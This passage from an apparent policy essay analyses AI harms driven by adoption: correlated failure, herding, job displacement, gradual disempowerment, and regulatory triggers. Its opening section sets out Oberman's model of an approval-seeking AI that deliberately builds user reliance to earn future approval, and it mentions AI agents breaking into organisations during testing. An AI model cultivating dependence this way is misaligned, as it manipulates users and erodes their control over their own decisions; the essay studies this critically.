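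In Oberman's numerical example, an engaging message loses the AI 0.1 points of approval but raises the user's reliance from zero to 0.01, which earns 0.01 points in every later round. Reliance doesn't fade, but each round counts 5% less to the AI than the one before. In a 15-round session, an engaging first message eventually earns 0.097 points, less than the 0.1 it loses, so the AI gives only helpful answers. In a 16-round session, it earns 0.102 points, so the AI starts to build reliance, even though its abilities and reward are the same.

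If the session never ends, the AI sends 64 engaging messages, and by then the user follows its advice about 47% of the time. If each round counts only 1% less to the AI than the one before, it keeps sending them until the user follows its advice about 90% of the time.

Testing the AI's influence before release would reveal little, because the influence grows afterwards. Oberman shows that erasing the AI's memory often enough removes its incentive to make users rely on it. A fixed limit on reliance would restrict how much control the user can lose in future. Neither measure would reverse harm that bad advice has already done.

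The result depends on the AI pursuing approval over a whole relationship. A model that seeks approval only for its next answer has no reason to accept less approval now to gain more later. Oberman also assumes that people either follow advice or do what they would have done anyway, although in practice many use advice to make a better plan of their own. He leaves out changes in what people want and the loss of skill that might make it harder to stop relying on AI. The high ratings that Sharma and colleagues found are consistent with his assumption that reliance increases approval, but their finding doesn't test it. None of the numbers in his example come from data on real users.

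The model shows that the danger to one person can grow with the depth and length of use while the AI's capability stays the same, but not what happens when millions of people rely on AI. Oberman points out that society might struggle to enforce limits on reliance, because the people enforcing them would also be users.

### Whether AI is already weakening institutions

*Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that today's models can weaken institutions even if every model is well aligned. The most testable of its six examples is a public agency that receives more submissions than it can read.

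Writing an appeal or a request for public records used to take some effort, which kept the number of submissions manageable. AI removes most of that effort, but agencies are often legally required to process every submission. They may respond with fees or more complicated forms, which would shut out the people with the least time and money.

Large numbers of requests can overwhelm agencies. After the 2020 American election, activists flooded local election offices with requests for records, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert staff from running elections to finding documents. The activists did this without advanced AI, so the episode is evidence that officials' time is limited, but not that AI has made the problem worse.

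Officials' limited time also creates a threshold above which requests pile up. Suppose an office can answer 1,000 requests a month and receives 900. If AI raises the number received to 1,200, the backlog grows by 200 a month, and after a year a new request waits 2.4 months.

To confirm that this is happening, researchers would first need records of how many submissions agencies receive and how long people wait. Showing that AI caused an increase is harder, because software that detects AI-written text works poorly on text that someone has edited. Researchers could instead contact a random sample of the people named on submissions and ask how they wrote them. They could also compare agencies that accept anonymous submissions online with similar agencies that check people's identity, before and after chatbots became common. If floods of automated submissions are the problem, backlogs should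 have grown mainly at the agencies that don't check identity.

Proving the claim would require evidence that well-founded submissions now get less attention, for instance that officials correct fewer of their own mistakes on appeal. A longer queue wouldn't be enough, because AI may help people with good cases who could never have written an appeal alone, and then the agency would be hearing from more of the public. If submissions doubled while waiting times and the quality of decisions stayed the same, the agency would have adapted. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that institutions adapted to the printing press and the internet, but they think AI is moving too fast for that to be reassuring.

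This is also only partly a risk of adoption, because one activist with one model could flood an office with appeals, much as one gang can send millions of phishing messages. An identity check might stop that activist, but it wouldn't stop a million citizens who each send one appeal written by AI.

### From personal reliance to institutional control

None of this evidence shows that people are losing control of their institutions. Someone may let Claude make her romantic decisions while her parliament works as well as before. A government could also stop needing its citizens even if all of them had accurate beliefs and acted on their own values.

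Sharma and colleagues suggest that people who work with AI may outcompete people who don't, and that if AI distorts the values in its users' work, more and more of the economy and culture will reflect values that people don't hold. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

A test would have to measure reliance and control in the same institution. Suppose officials at a benefits office approve decisions that an AI drafts. Researchers could insert drafts with known errors and count how many the officials catch. If the officials catch nine in ten in the first year and four in ten in the third, their review has become much weaker. The office could also turn off the AI for a few days each year to see how many cases its staff can still decide themselves.

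Researchers would then need to measure whether the office still follows elected politicians' instructions. When parliament changes the rules on who gets benefits, researchers could record how quickly and completely the office's decisions change, and compare this with offices that use less AI. If the offices that rely most on AI catch fewer errors and also respond less to new laws, that would be evidence that reliance is weakening public control. But those offices might respond faster, since it can be easier to change an AI's instructions than the habits of many officials.

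## Whether these are really capability risks

Firms buy AI because it has become good enough to use. Nobody would have let the language models of 2019 sort patients or pick shares, however cheap they were. A defender of the usual division can therefore argue that all four risks are indirectly capability risks, because better models lead to more adoption and more adoption leads to the harm. On this view, monitoring should still focus on the models.

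In terms of H(c, a), the claim is that a is itself a function of c. A rise in capability then affects harm in two ways:

total effect of c = direct effect of c + (effect of c on a) × (effect of a on harm)

For example, if a better model makes each user's losses 10% larger and attracts 20% more users, total losses rise by 32% (1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32). The critic would attribute the whole increase to capability. That would be fair if only capability ever changed adoption, and we could then leave the variable *a* out of the function.

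Even then, the cause of adoption wouldn't determine how to prevent the harm. Penicillin spread because it worked, but doctors fight antibiotic resistance by trying to reduce how much people use the drugs they have, not by looking for weaker ones.

Factors other than capability clearly affect adoption. Firms in the same country can generally buy the same models on the same day, yet large firms are far more likely to use them.

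### When adoption and capability move apart

The clearest cases of adoption changing while capability stays the same come from law. Italy's 2023 ban cut its residents off from ChatGPT while people in France kept using the same model. The American order of June 2026 took away all of Fable 5's users in an evening without changing what the model could do.

Law can also raise adoption. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) gives two examples. A US law passed in 2000 made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped people trust online transactions. In 2016, aviation regulators set clear rules for small drones, and the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly. These examples are weaker evidence than the bans, since the technology was probably improving at the same time.

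Price should also affect how widely AI is used. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) estimated that models had become 100 times cheaper over three years, so a task that once cost $50 would cost 50 cents. Making an old model cheaper doesn't advance frontier capability, but it lets more people afford to use it. It is unclear how much of AI's spread came from price alone, because models improved while they got cheaper.

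Habit can hold back adoption even as capability rises. "Thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer, were a large technical advance. Yet nearly a year after they reached ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. The newsletter also cites a survey of American doctors in which the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was 11% in 2023 and about 12% in 2024, although the models improved a good deal in between.

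Use of the thinking models jumped when OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, because ChatGPT began switching to them automatically. People didn't have to learn anything or change their habits. GPT-5 was also a new model, which may have contributed to the jump, but the automatic switching was a product design choice.

The critic could reply that these are only delays, and that over a few decades people will use whatever works. This happened with electricity, whose gains took nearly 40 years from Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. But a capable technology can also stay rare for a very long time. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that fear of accidents led to a public backlash against nuclear power in many countries, which severely limited its use.

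### How use pays for better models

Capability and adoption also increase each other. Revenue from users funds the computing and staff needed to build better models, which attract more users. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports that the major AI companies' combined annual revenues grew more than tenfold in about two years. Investors speed the process up by paying for data centres before the customers arrive, so expected adoption can raise capability too.

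Because adoption and capability each increase the other, it is hard to say which is responsible for a change. Suppose a new law lets doctors use AI, and the number of users rises by 10%. The extra revenue pays for a better model, which adds another 5%, and the revenue from those users pays for an improvement that adds 2.5%, and so on, for a total of 20%. Half of the growth came through better models, but none of it would have happened without the law.

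Adoption and capability have recently risen together. In little more than a year, ChatGPT's user base grew by half and the share of American firms using AI grew by about two fifths, while an OpenAI model reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. If some harm from AI also rose in that time, we couldn't tell from these figures how much of the increase came from wider use and how much from greater capability.

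To see how bad the problem is, suppose that capability and adoption have both doubled on some scale, and that harm has become four times as large. At least three theories fit perfectly:

| Harm is proportional to | Both double | Only adoption doubles | Only capability doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability squared | 4 times | No change | 4 times |
| Adoption squared | 4 times | 4 times | No change |
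| Capability × adoption | 4 times | 2 times | 2 times |

The theory that these risks grow with capability and the theory that they grow with adoption both fit the past, but they predict different outcomes if AI companies stopped improving their models. Another year in which capability and adoption both double wouldn't help us choose between the theories. We would need cases where only one of the two changes, so a short ban on AI in one country can be more informative than years of global statistics. Comparing firms that use the same model to different extents also helps, as long as the heavy users don't differ in other ways.

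### The test applied to the four risks

The fixed-capability test avoids some of this difficulty because it depends on what today's models could do at full adoption, whatever caused the adoption. A risk that needs better models as well as adoption passes the weak form of the test.

| Risk | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated failure | Strong form | Today's models already share errors, and an essential service could depend on them |
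| Herding | Strong form, on weaker evidence | Even simple trading programs can all sell at once |
| Mass displacement | Weak form | Today's models probably can't take over enough whole jobs |
| Gradual disempowerment | Weak form | AI would have to replace people in nearly every role |

Whether correlated failure is really a capability risk depends on how far adoption of today's models could go. If hospitals would never trust them with triage, for example, adoption would be too limited for a catastrophe. But organisations sometimes give software more authority than it deserves. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are generally sceptical of AI catastrophes, accept that an agent in control of almost every consumer device could cause "catastrophically widespread data loss".

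Herding by AI trading systems counts as a capability risk only on a generous reading, because markets crashed long before AI existed. AI adds a new way for a crash to happen and perhaps makes one more likely. Better models could increase the danger if their trades become more alike as they improve, but the danger doesn't depend on that improvement.

I am least sure about displacement. Most firms report no effect on employment, but that could be because AI can't do the jobs or because firms haven't yet used it to do them. If today's models could already do a third of all jobs, displacement would pass the strong form too.

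The critic is about half right. Progress at the frontier is part of the cause of displacement and disempowerment, but correlated failure and herding would remain dangerous even if that progress stopped.

### Harm without adoption

The usual division holds up better for attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Criminals can use it without going through procurement, staff training or regulatory approval. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations during testing, before any public release. Serious harm can therefore come before adoption, and a regulator tracking only customer numbers would have had no warning of these break-ins.

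### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that harm depends mostly on deployment, but they find this reassuring because deployment is slow. *AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of new methods, the development of products, individual decisions to adopt them, and their wider spread through society. Each stage has its own speed limit. Organisations change how they work much more slowly than laboratories can make breakthroughs, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades, even if the technology itself improves quickly.

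They have some good evidence for this. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or child abuse, and found that most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. Newer methods are harder to check, and their failures make hospitals cautious. For example, the health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which usually meant the doctor already suspected an infection.

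If adoption is slow, institutions have time to notice and correct mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should aim for resilience, which means preparing before harm occurs so that it does less damage. They prefer this to restricting most people's access to powerful models, partly because relying on a few models creates a single point of failure. They compare this risk to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

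They also expect people to stay in charge, because more and more jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it. This would answer much of the case for gradual disempowerment. But they acknowledge that if a person has to approve every decision, people tend to approve without really checking, or a less careful competitor wins. They favour audits and monitoring instead, with people stepping in only when needed. That would keep people in control only if they could still tell when to step in.

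Their position hasn't changed much since. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think people and organisations will limit how fast society changes. Fast adoption in important work would therefore be evidence against their view, but a new record on a test of AI ability would not.

### Fast consumers and slow firms

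Consumers have taken up AI quickly. Generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, according to the directors of Stanford's AI Index (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). In the United States, 62% of people said they used it in May 2026, as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply, fairly, that such figures measure how many people have tried AI, not how much they rely on it. They cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but only for an estimated 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They also noted in 2025 that ChatGPT's growth had slowed sharply after its first two months. That argument is weaker now because, by OpenAI's count, growth has sped up again.

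The evidence from inside firms mostly supports them. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of the American firms that used AI did so in three business functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds used it mainly to help people with their tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds measurable productivity gains in narrow tasks, but only early and mixed evidence of gains across the economy.

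In the same Census research, workers used AI at 23% of firms, although only 18% of firms had adopted it in a business function. Workers sometimes used it where the firm had not adopted it. For example, a hospital might have no official AI system while half its doctors ask the same chatbot about difficult cases. Its managers wouldn't have decided to depend on that chatbot, so they would have no reason to prepare for its mistakes.

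Narayanan and Kapoor accept that very rapid adoption could leave regulators too little time, though when they wrote in 2025 they had seen no example of such rapid adoption in high-stakes work. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, because capability might then advance much faster than they expect. Kapoor and colleagues have begun testing for this. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by AI agents.

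### When slow adoption doesn't help

Slow adoption is useful only if people find out about the harm in time. Suppose a danger begins when adoption reaches 40%, people take five years to notice it, and governments take another ten to act. If adoption grows by 2 percentage points a year, it will have reached 70% by then. If it grows by 8 points, everyone will have adopted the technology after seven and a half years, before governments do anything. The overshoot is the speed of adoption multiplied by the delay:

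overshoot = points of adoption added per year × (years to notice + years to act)

Slowness helps, but a long enough delay in responding can cancel the benefit. Slow change may also make that delay longer, because people notice a sudden change more easily than a gradual one. Leaded petrol spread gradually, and the American government still took decades to act.

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of cars and social media supports a similar point. If a self-driving car hits someone, everyone can see which company's product failed, and the company may lose its licence. But researchers can argue for years about whether social media is the cause of harm to teenagers or democracy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media, and their optimism is well founded for the uses that resemble cars.

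Correlated failure is harder still, because a shared model may give no warning before it fails. In that case, another decade of slow adoption would mostly produce more good results. Resilience is the right aim here because spare beds and trained nurses help even if nobody foresaw the failure.

Gradual disempowerment may be the hardest case for the view that more time helps people respond to these risks. If the harm is a loss of the ability to correct mistakes, people will have less power to respond by the time they notice it, and more time may not help them.

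### How much more capability the harms need

Carlini is more worried about what AI could do soon. In an essay he wrote in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, he argued that several large harms need models only somewhat better than those of March 2025. His main concern is that AI lowers the cost of attacks. A criminal used to need hours or days of research to write a convincing phishing message, so only rich victims were worth the effort. A model can do that research for almost nothing, so it becomes worthwhile to target everyone.

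He thought that phishing on a huge scale needed models "not much better" than existing ones, that mass surveillance needed models a little better, and that mass unemployment would require models "quite a bit better". His essay therefore supports only part of the claim that present capability is enough, and it is consistent with the weak verdict on displacement. Phishing and surveillance also don't need wide adoption, since one gang or one government can use a model very heavily.

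Models have become much better since he wrote. If he was right, they probably now meet the requirements for phishing and surveillance, but nobody knows how much of "quite a bit better" has already happened. He thought that if governments did nothing, there was at least a 10% chance that American unemployment would exceed 10% within five years. That would be a severe recession, but much less severe than a fifth of workers going without jobs for years.

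Carlini also describes a harm that comes from adoption but never becomes a catastrophe. He thinks that as people use flawed models everywhere, small mistakes could easily do a billion dollars of damage across a few hundred million people. Each person would lose only about three dollars, so few would complain.

Carlini is less sure about political power, which he says is far from his expertise. A dictator has to keep perhaps 10% to 20% of the population content, because he needs people to run the police and manage the money. If AI could do that work, he might need the support of only a much smaller group. This resembles the first steps of the argument for gradual disempowerment.

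### A more exact division

Sorting AI harms by what has to increase before they become catastrophic would be more accurate than the usual division by size, which puts catastrophes under capability and everyday harms under adoption.

| What the catastrophe depends on | What has to happen | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capability alone | A model becomes able to do the damage, and one user is enough | Help with making a biological weapon; an agent that can break into well-defended systems |
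| Adoption alone | More people and institutions rely on models that already exist | Correlated failure; herding |
| Capability × adoption | AI becomes able to do more of people's work, and people hand that work over | Mass displacement; gradual disempowerment |

"Adoption alone" means that models are already capable enough for these risks to grow without further progress. Capability still matters, since nobody would adopt a useless model.

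Displacement is almost literally the product of capability and adoption. The share of work that AI takes over is the share it could do multiplied by the share of that work that employers give it. If AI could do 60% of all work, employers would have to hand over half of that to reach the 30% in Levy Yeyati's scenarios. If they handed over only a tenth, AI would take over 6%. If AI could do only 15% of all work, it could not take over more than 15%, even if employers handed over all of it.

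Gradual disempowerment requires that AI be able to do close to 100% of the work in nearly every important role, and that people hand over close to 100% of the work it can do. If AI could do 95% of a government's work and the government handed over 95% of that, people would still do about a tenth of the work. They might be able to use that tenth to bargain, unless it consisted of tasks the government could do without.

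Cyberattacks can belong in more than one row. Breaking into a well-defended hospital may require a very capable AI agent but only one attacker. Fooling an AI agent that many hospitals use might not require an advanced model, and the damage would depend on how many hospitals had adopted the agent.

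## Regulating by use rather than by capability

Most laws that put safety duties on AI developers base those duties on how much computing power went into a model, a rough proxy for its capability. A few use the number of users or revenue instead, but lawmakers wrote none of these mainly to address correlated failure, herding or job losses.

### What triggers legal duties now

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for developers on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. *Article 51*, in the current text from the AI Act Service Desk, presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" that put it in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations such as a multiplication). Ten thousand AI chips, each doing 400 trillion operations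 a second, would take about 29 days to reach that total.

The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII of the Act lists the factors the Commission must consider, including the number of registered end users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. That is a low bar, since the EU has more than 30 million businesses. But passing it doesn't automatically put a model in the strictest class, because the Commission also considers the other factors.

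The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online services, not models. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same revenue figure and takes effect in January 2027. Revenue tends to rise with use, but the revenue threshold in these laws mainly serves to spare small companies. A firm that earned billions from a mediocre model used by every bank would have no duties under either law.

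| Law | What it counts | Threshold | Use of the criterion so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Training compute | 10²⁵ operations | Applies by presumption |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Business users, among other factors | 10,000 in the EU | No publicly known designation |
| Digital Services Act | Monthly users of a service | 45 million in the EU | ChatGPT, August 2026 |
| California and New York | Training compute and revenue | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million | Applies automatically |

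The Commission has apparently never designated an AI model as a systemic risk because of how many people use it. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, so such a designation would be public. The Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over these models only since 2 August 2026. Its first requests for information, later that month, were about safety, security and copyright, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

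The closest example of regulation by use is ChatGPT, which on 31 August 2026 became the first AI chatbot in the strictest tier of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The Commission classified it as a search engine because it can search the web. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly EU users of that function (Search Engine Journal, *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that search users are only some of ChatGPT's users, and that it is unsettled how far the DSA's duties cover conversations that don't involve a search.

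One advantage of regulating the service rather than the model is that the duties continue when OpenAI replaces the model behind ChatGPT. But the risks OpenAI must assess, as listed in Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, are those of a website, such as illegal content and effects on children and elections. Nothing on that list covers hospitals that can no longer work without the service. The most useful provision for adoption risks may be the right of approved researchers to request data from OpenAI, which could show how heavily people rely on ChatGPT.

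### What a count of users misses

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues argue that counting a model's users is feasible. They propose that companies report each month how many people sent more than a set number of requests to each model. Most companies probably track this already. Surveys would be a poor substitute, because few people know which version of a model they are using. Röttger and colleagues would treat reach as a factor in systemic risk only for models with millions of users.

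Röttger and colleagues count only people who use a model directly. If five loan officers use a model to decide 100,000 applications, the count is five. This restriction is reasonable because almost every internet user encounters some AI output, but it makes the count a poor measure of how much depends on the model.

They also write that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes". That seems right for the danger they studied, a popular chatbot's biases slowly influencing what people believe. But they deliberately left out job losses and the use of models in hospitals, infrastructure and finance, so their conclusion doesn't cover the four risks here. For those risks, a regulator would need to know what share of a service's decisions rests on one model, and whether anyone could take over from it.

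### When every user acts reasonably

With a dangerous model, a regulator can deal with one company. Adoption risks are harder because each user may be making a sensible choice.

In the earlier hospital example, the shared diagnostic model saves 40 lives a year at each hospital, but its yearly joint failure kills 400 people if 20 hospitals use the model. If one more hospital joins, the failure kills 441, or 21 at each hospital. The new hospital saves 40 of its patients and loses 21, so joining looks like a good decision to that hospital. But it also causes 20 more deaths at the other hospitals, so in total one more person dies each year than if it had not joined.

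A court would struggle to find anyone at fault. The hospital helped its own patients, and the developer sold it the same product it had sold to the first 20. Regulators therefore have to change what the hospitals do as a group. They could limit how many hospitals share a model, charge each one for the risk it adds to the others, or make a joint failure less deadly.

### Oversight of critical suppliers

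The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is probably the existing law closest to a rule based on adoption. Since January 2025 it has let financial supervisors designate technology suppliers as critical based on how many important firms depend on them, for which functions, and how easily those firms could replace them. In November 2025 the supervisors named 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. No specialist AI laboratory was on the list, though many banks use AI models through those clouds.

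Supervisors can inspect a critical supplier and recommend changes, and the supplier pays for the oversight. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to stop using the supplier, but this is of little use if the banks have no alternative. A similar regime in Britain, in which the Treasury designates the suppliers, also began in January 2025. A year later, Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any.

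This is the most practical of the measures against correlated failure, because the legal tools exist and governments could copy them for hospitals and power grids. Its main weakness is that it doesn't make a supplier's customers any less alike, even when good oversight makes the supplier more reliable.

Customers also need a way to keep operating when the supplier fails. In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions, as in a Ukrainian programme launched in 2022. She also asked whether key firms should keep completely separate backup systems. Either would be expensive, since firms would pay for capacity they hope never to use.

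### Measuring whether models fail together

Regulators could test the main models on the same questions and publish how often they make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues' larger comparison on HELM covered about a million answers, which would cost only about $10,000 at an assumed price of one cent each. Finding out which models hospitals and banks use, and collecting test cases that resemble their work, would be more expensive. Publishing the questions that every model gets wrong would also help attackers, so regulators would have to keep some results private.

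A rule that every hospital group must use several suppliers would be easier to enforce, but it may do little about shared errors, since the evidence suggests that good models from different companies often err on the same cases. If one model's errors have a variance of 1, then by the earlier formula, averaging two suppliers' models with a correlation of 0.6 reduces the variance to 0.8, and averaging five reduces it only to 0.68. Two models with a correlation of 0.2 would do better, at 0.6.

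A regulator should care more about how different hospitals' AI systems are than about how many there are. At present nobody knows how to buy a very capable model that fails differently from its rivals. An older statistical program or a trained nurse may be the most practical source of variety, even if either is usually less accurate. Having several suppliers would still protect hospitals against an outage at one of them.

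### Trading halts for AI agents

In the same speech, Breeden asked whether markets need safeguards like "circuit breakers or kill switches" to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a crash. She raised this as a question for research, not as a proposal. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of AI agents cause herding. Euronext described the speech as a change after years of the Bank insisting that existing rules were enough.

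Stock exchanges already have circuit breakers. American markets pause for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7% in a day, pause again at 13%, and close at 20%. They paused four times in March 2020. During the flash crash of 2010, a five-second pause in one futures market was enough for prices to start recovering, which suggests that even very short halts can help when computers are trading.

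Halts can also cause the panic they are meant to prevent. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. AI agents with access to the rules might do the same thing faster.

Halting all trading is simpler, and probably safer, than halting only AI agents. European rules already require firms to mark orders from algorithms and to be able to shut their own algorithms down. But the mark doesn't distinguish a language model from a simple program, and it misses people who sell because a chatbot told them to. An AI-only halt would also stop the AI agents that were about to buy.

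The Financial Stability Board proposed a different check in June 2026. Under its non-binding guidance, according to Reuters (2026), firms would limit what AI agents can do and require human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a set size. A size limit could stop one disastrous trade, but herding can consist of many smaller trades that each fall below it. If the limit were $1 million, a thousand agents could each sell $900,000 of shares without anyone's approval, for a total of $900 million. Breeden thinks it is unrealistic to have a person approve everything agents do.

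Limits on borrowing may help more than either measure. In the earlier example, a fund that could hold five times its own money had to sell a sixth of its shares after a 4% fall. If it could hold only twice its own money, it would have to sell about 4% of them. Such a limit works whether the traders are people or machines, though it also lowers profits in good years and leaves less money for buying shares.

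### Retraining and income support

Governments could decide in advance that help for displaced workers will start automatically when job losses pass a set rate. The United States already does this on a small scale. Its Extended Benefits programme pays for extra weeks of unemployment insurance, without new legislation, when, for example, the share of insured workers claiming benefits in a state reaches 5% and is at least 20% higher than in the same period of the previous two years.

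An automatic programme should not depend on proof that AI caused the job losses. The United States had a separate programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, for workers who lost their jobs to imports. Workers had to petition the government to certify that trade was to blame, and Congress let the programme lapse in 2022. Proving that AI was to blame would be harder, since economists with millions of payroll records can't agree on whether it is.

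A trigger based on the unemployment rate would leave out people who have given up looking for work, the group Levy Yeyati worries about most. One based on the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job would include them but miss graduates who never got a first job, so it would need a separate measure for younger people.

Money can reach people within weeks, but a college can't hire and train teachers that fast. Levy Yeyati wants training places ready before displacement peaks, but they will look like a waste until people need them. As an invented example, suppose a country with 100 million workers keeps a million places ready. If each place costs $4,000 a year to keep ready and $20,000 a year when someone uses it, readiness would cost $4 billion a year and full use $20 billion. The larger difficulty is knowing what to teach if AI is still becoming able to do new jobs.

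### Keeping people able to take over

Public institutions could guard against gradual disempowerment by keeping both the legal power to overrule AI and enough people who know how to do the work without it. The EU AI Act will require human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. But that duty applies to each system separately, and an office could comply while losing almost everyone who can decide a case unaided.

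Institutions have acted before to keep old skills alive. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because it feared that autopilots were weakening their skills. The US Naval Academy went back to teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation.

Suppose a benefits office has 100 caseworkers who cost $60,000 each a year, and AI would let 20 of them do all the work. Cutting 80 jobs would save $4.8 million a year. Keeping 40 caseworkers instead of 20, and having them decide some cases without AI, would give up $1.2 million, a quarter of that saving.

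That seems affordable for courts, tax offices and benefits agencies, but those 20 extra people will always be a target for budget cuts. It also does nothing to protect the influence people have because firms need their labour. So this measure could slow gradual disempowerment in the state, but nobody has shown that it could do more.

### What a pause in frontier training leaves untouched

In 2026 some people called for a pause in training more capable models. A pause would directly address the dangers that come from capability alone, such as a model that can help one person build a biological weapon, if existing models can't already do so. Gradual disempowerment requires AI that can replace people in nearly every role, and a pause would also keep AI from reaching that level.

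A pause would limit how far displacement could go, but displacement could still grow within that limit. Suppose today's models could do 20% of all work, and employers have handed over a tenth of that, or 2% of all work. If employers have handed over half by the end of a five-year pause, AI will do 10% of all work. Without the pause, models might become able to do 40% of all work, and with the same half handed over, AI would do 20%. In this invented case, the pause halves displacement, but AI's share of work still grows fivefold.

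Correlated failure and herding could grow as fast during a pause as before it. They might even grow faster, because companies could use their training chips to serve more customers at lower prices. Attackers would also have longer to study models that no longer changed. But slower developers could catch up with the leaders, which might spread use across more suppliers, and researchers could run long studies of models that people were still using.

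Enforcing a pause also gets harder as training gets cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A pause is still worth considering for the risks it addresses, but a government that relied on it alone would leave hospitals, banks and exchanges as exposed as before.

### The case against slowing adoption

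Slowing adoption can cost lives. In the hospital example with a joint failure every year, the best number of hospitals to share the model was 20. Now suppose that the model fails only once in ten years. Total deaths per year for *a* hospitals are then, on average,

5,000 − 40a + a²/10

With a limit of 20 hospitals, there would be 4,240 deaths a year, compared with 2,000 if all 100 hospitals used the model. A regulator who overestimated the failure rate and kept the limit would cause 2,240 extra deaths a year. The regulator might still prefer a limit somewhere below 100, because a failure at all 100 hospitals would kill 10,000 people at once, more than the country could cope with. But that limit would also cause extra deaths, and nobody knows the true failure rate of a new model.

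Limiting adoption would also harm some groups more than others. Large firms are well ahead in adopting AI, so a limit on new users would protect them from smaller rivals. A country with few doctors may gain more from a mediocre diagnostic model than a country with many, just as some countries would gain from using more antibiotics. A worldwide limit on the speed of adoption would hold back the people who have the fewest alternatives.

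Some use would move abroad. Traders can send orders to another country's exchange, and during Italy's ban on ChatGPT many people could still reach it with software that hid their location. Emergency care is much harder to move. National rules on adoption are therefore more practical for hospitals, power grids and government offices than for trading or software.

These objections are good reasons not to slow all AI use. They are weaker against measures that make failures less harmful without limiting adoption, such as spare beds, training places and regular practice without AI. Breeden takes roughly this position. She wants central banks to promote responsible adoption because she expects AI to be an important source of growth, and most of her proposals are about resilience.

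### Level triggers and speed triggers

Whatever measure a government prefers, it has to decide when to use it. If it waits for widespread adoption, it faces Collingridge's dilemma, because by then the adoption may be hard to reverse.

ChatGPT's designation shows how late a rule based on adoption can take effect. In October 2025, OpenAI reported 120.4 million monthly EU users of its search function, almost three times the DSA threshold, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reported that the Commission aimed to decide in the first quarter of 2026. The Commission took until the end of August. The duties begin in January 2027, more than 14 months after OpenAI published the figure.

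A speed trigger fires when adoption is growing quickly, even if its level is still low. Suppose adoption starts at 10% in two countries and becomes very hard to reverse once it passes 60%. Each government needs three years to act after a trigger fires. A level trigger fires when adoption reaches 40%, and a speed trigger fires after any year in which adoption rises by at least 5 percentage points.

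| | Slow country, 2 points a year | Fast country, 10 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Level trigger fires | Year 15, at 40% | Year 3, at 40% |
| Government acts | Year 18, at 46%, in time | Year 6, at 70%, too late |
| Speed trigger fires | Never | Year 1, at 20% |
| Government acts | Never; adoption passes 60% after year 25 | Year 4, at 50%, in time |

Neither trigger works in both countries. A better rule would estimate where adoption will be by the time the government can act, and fire when

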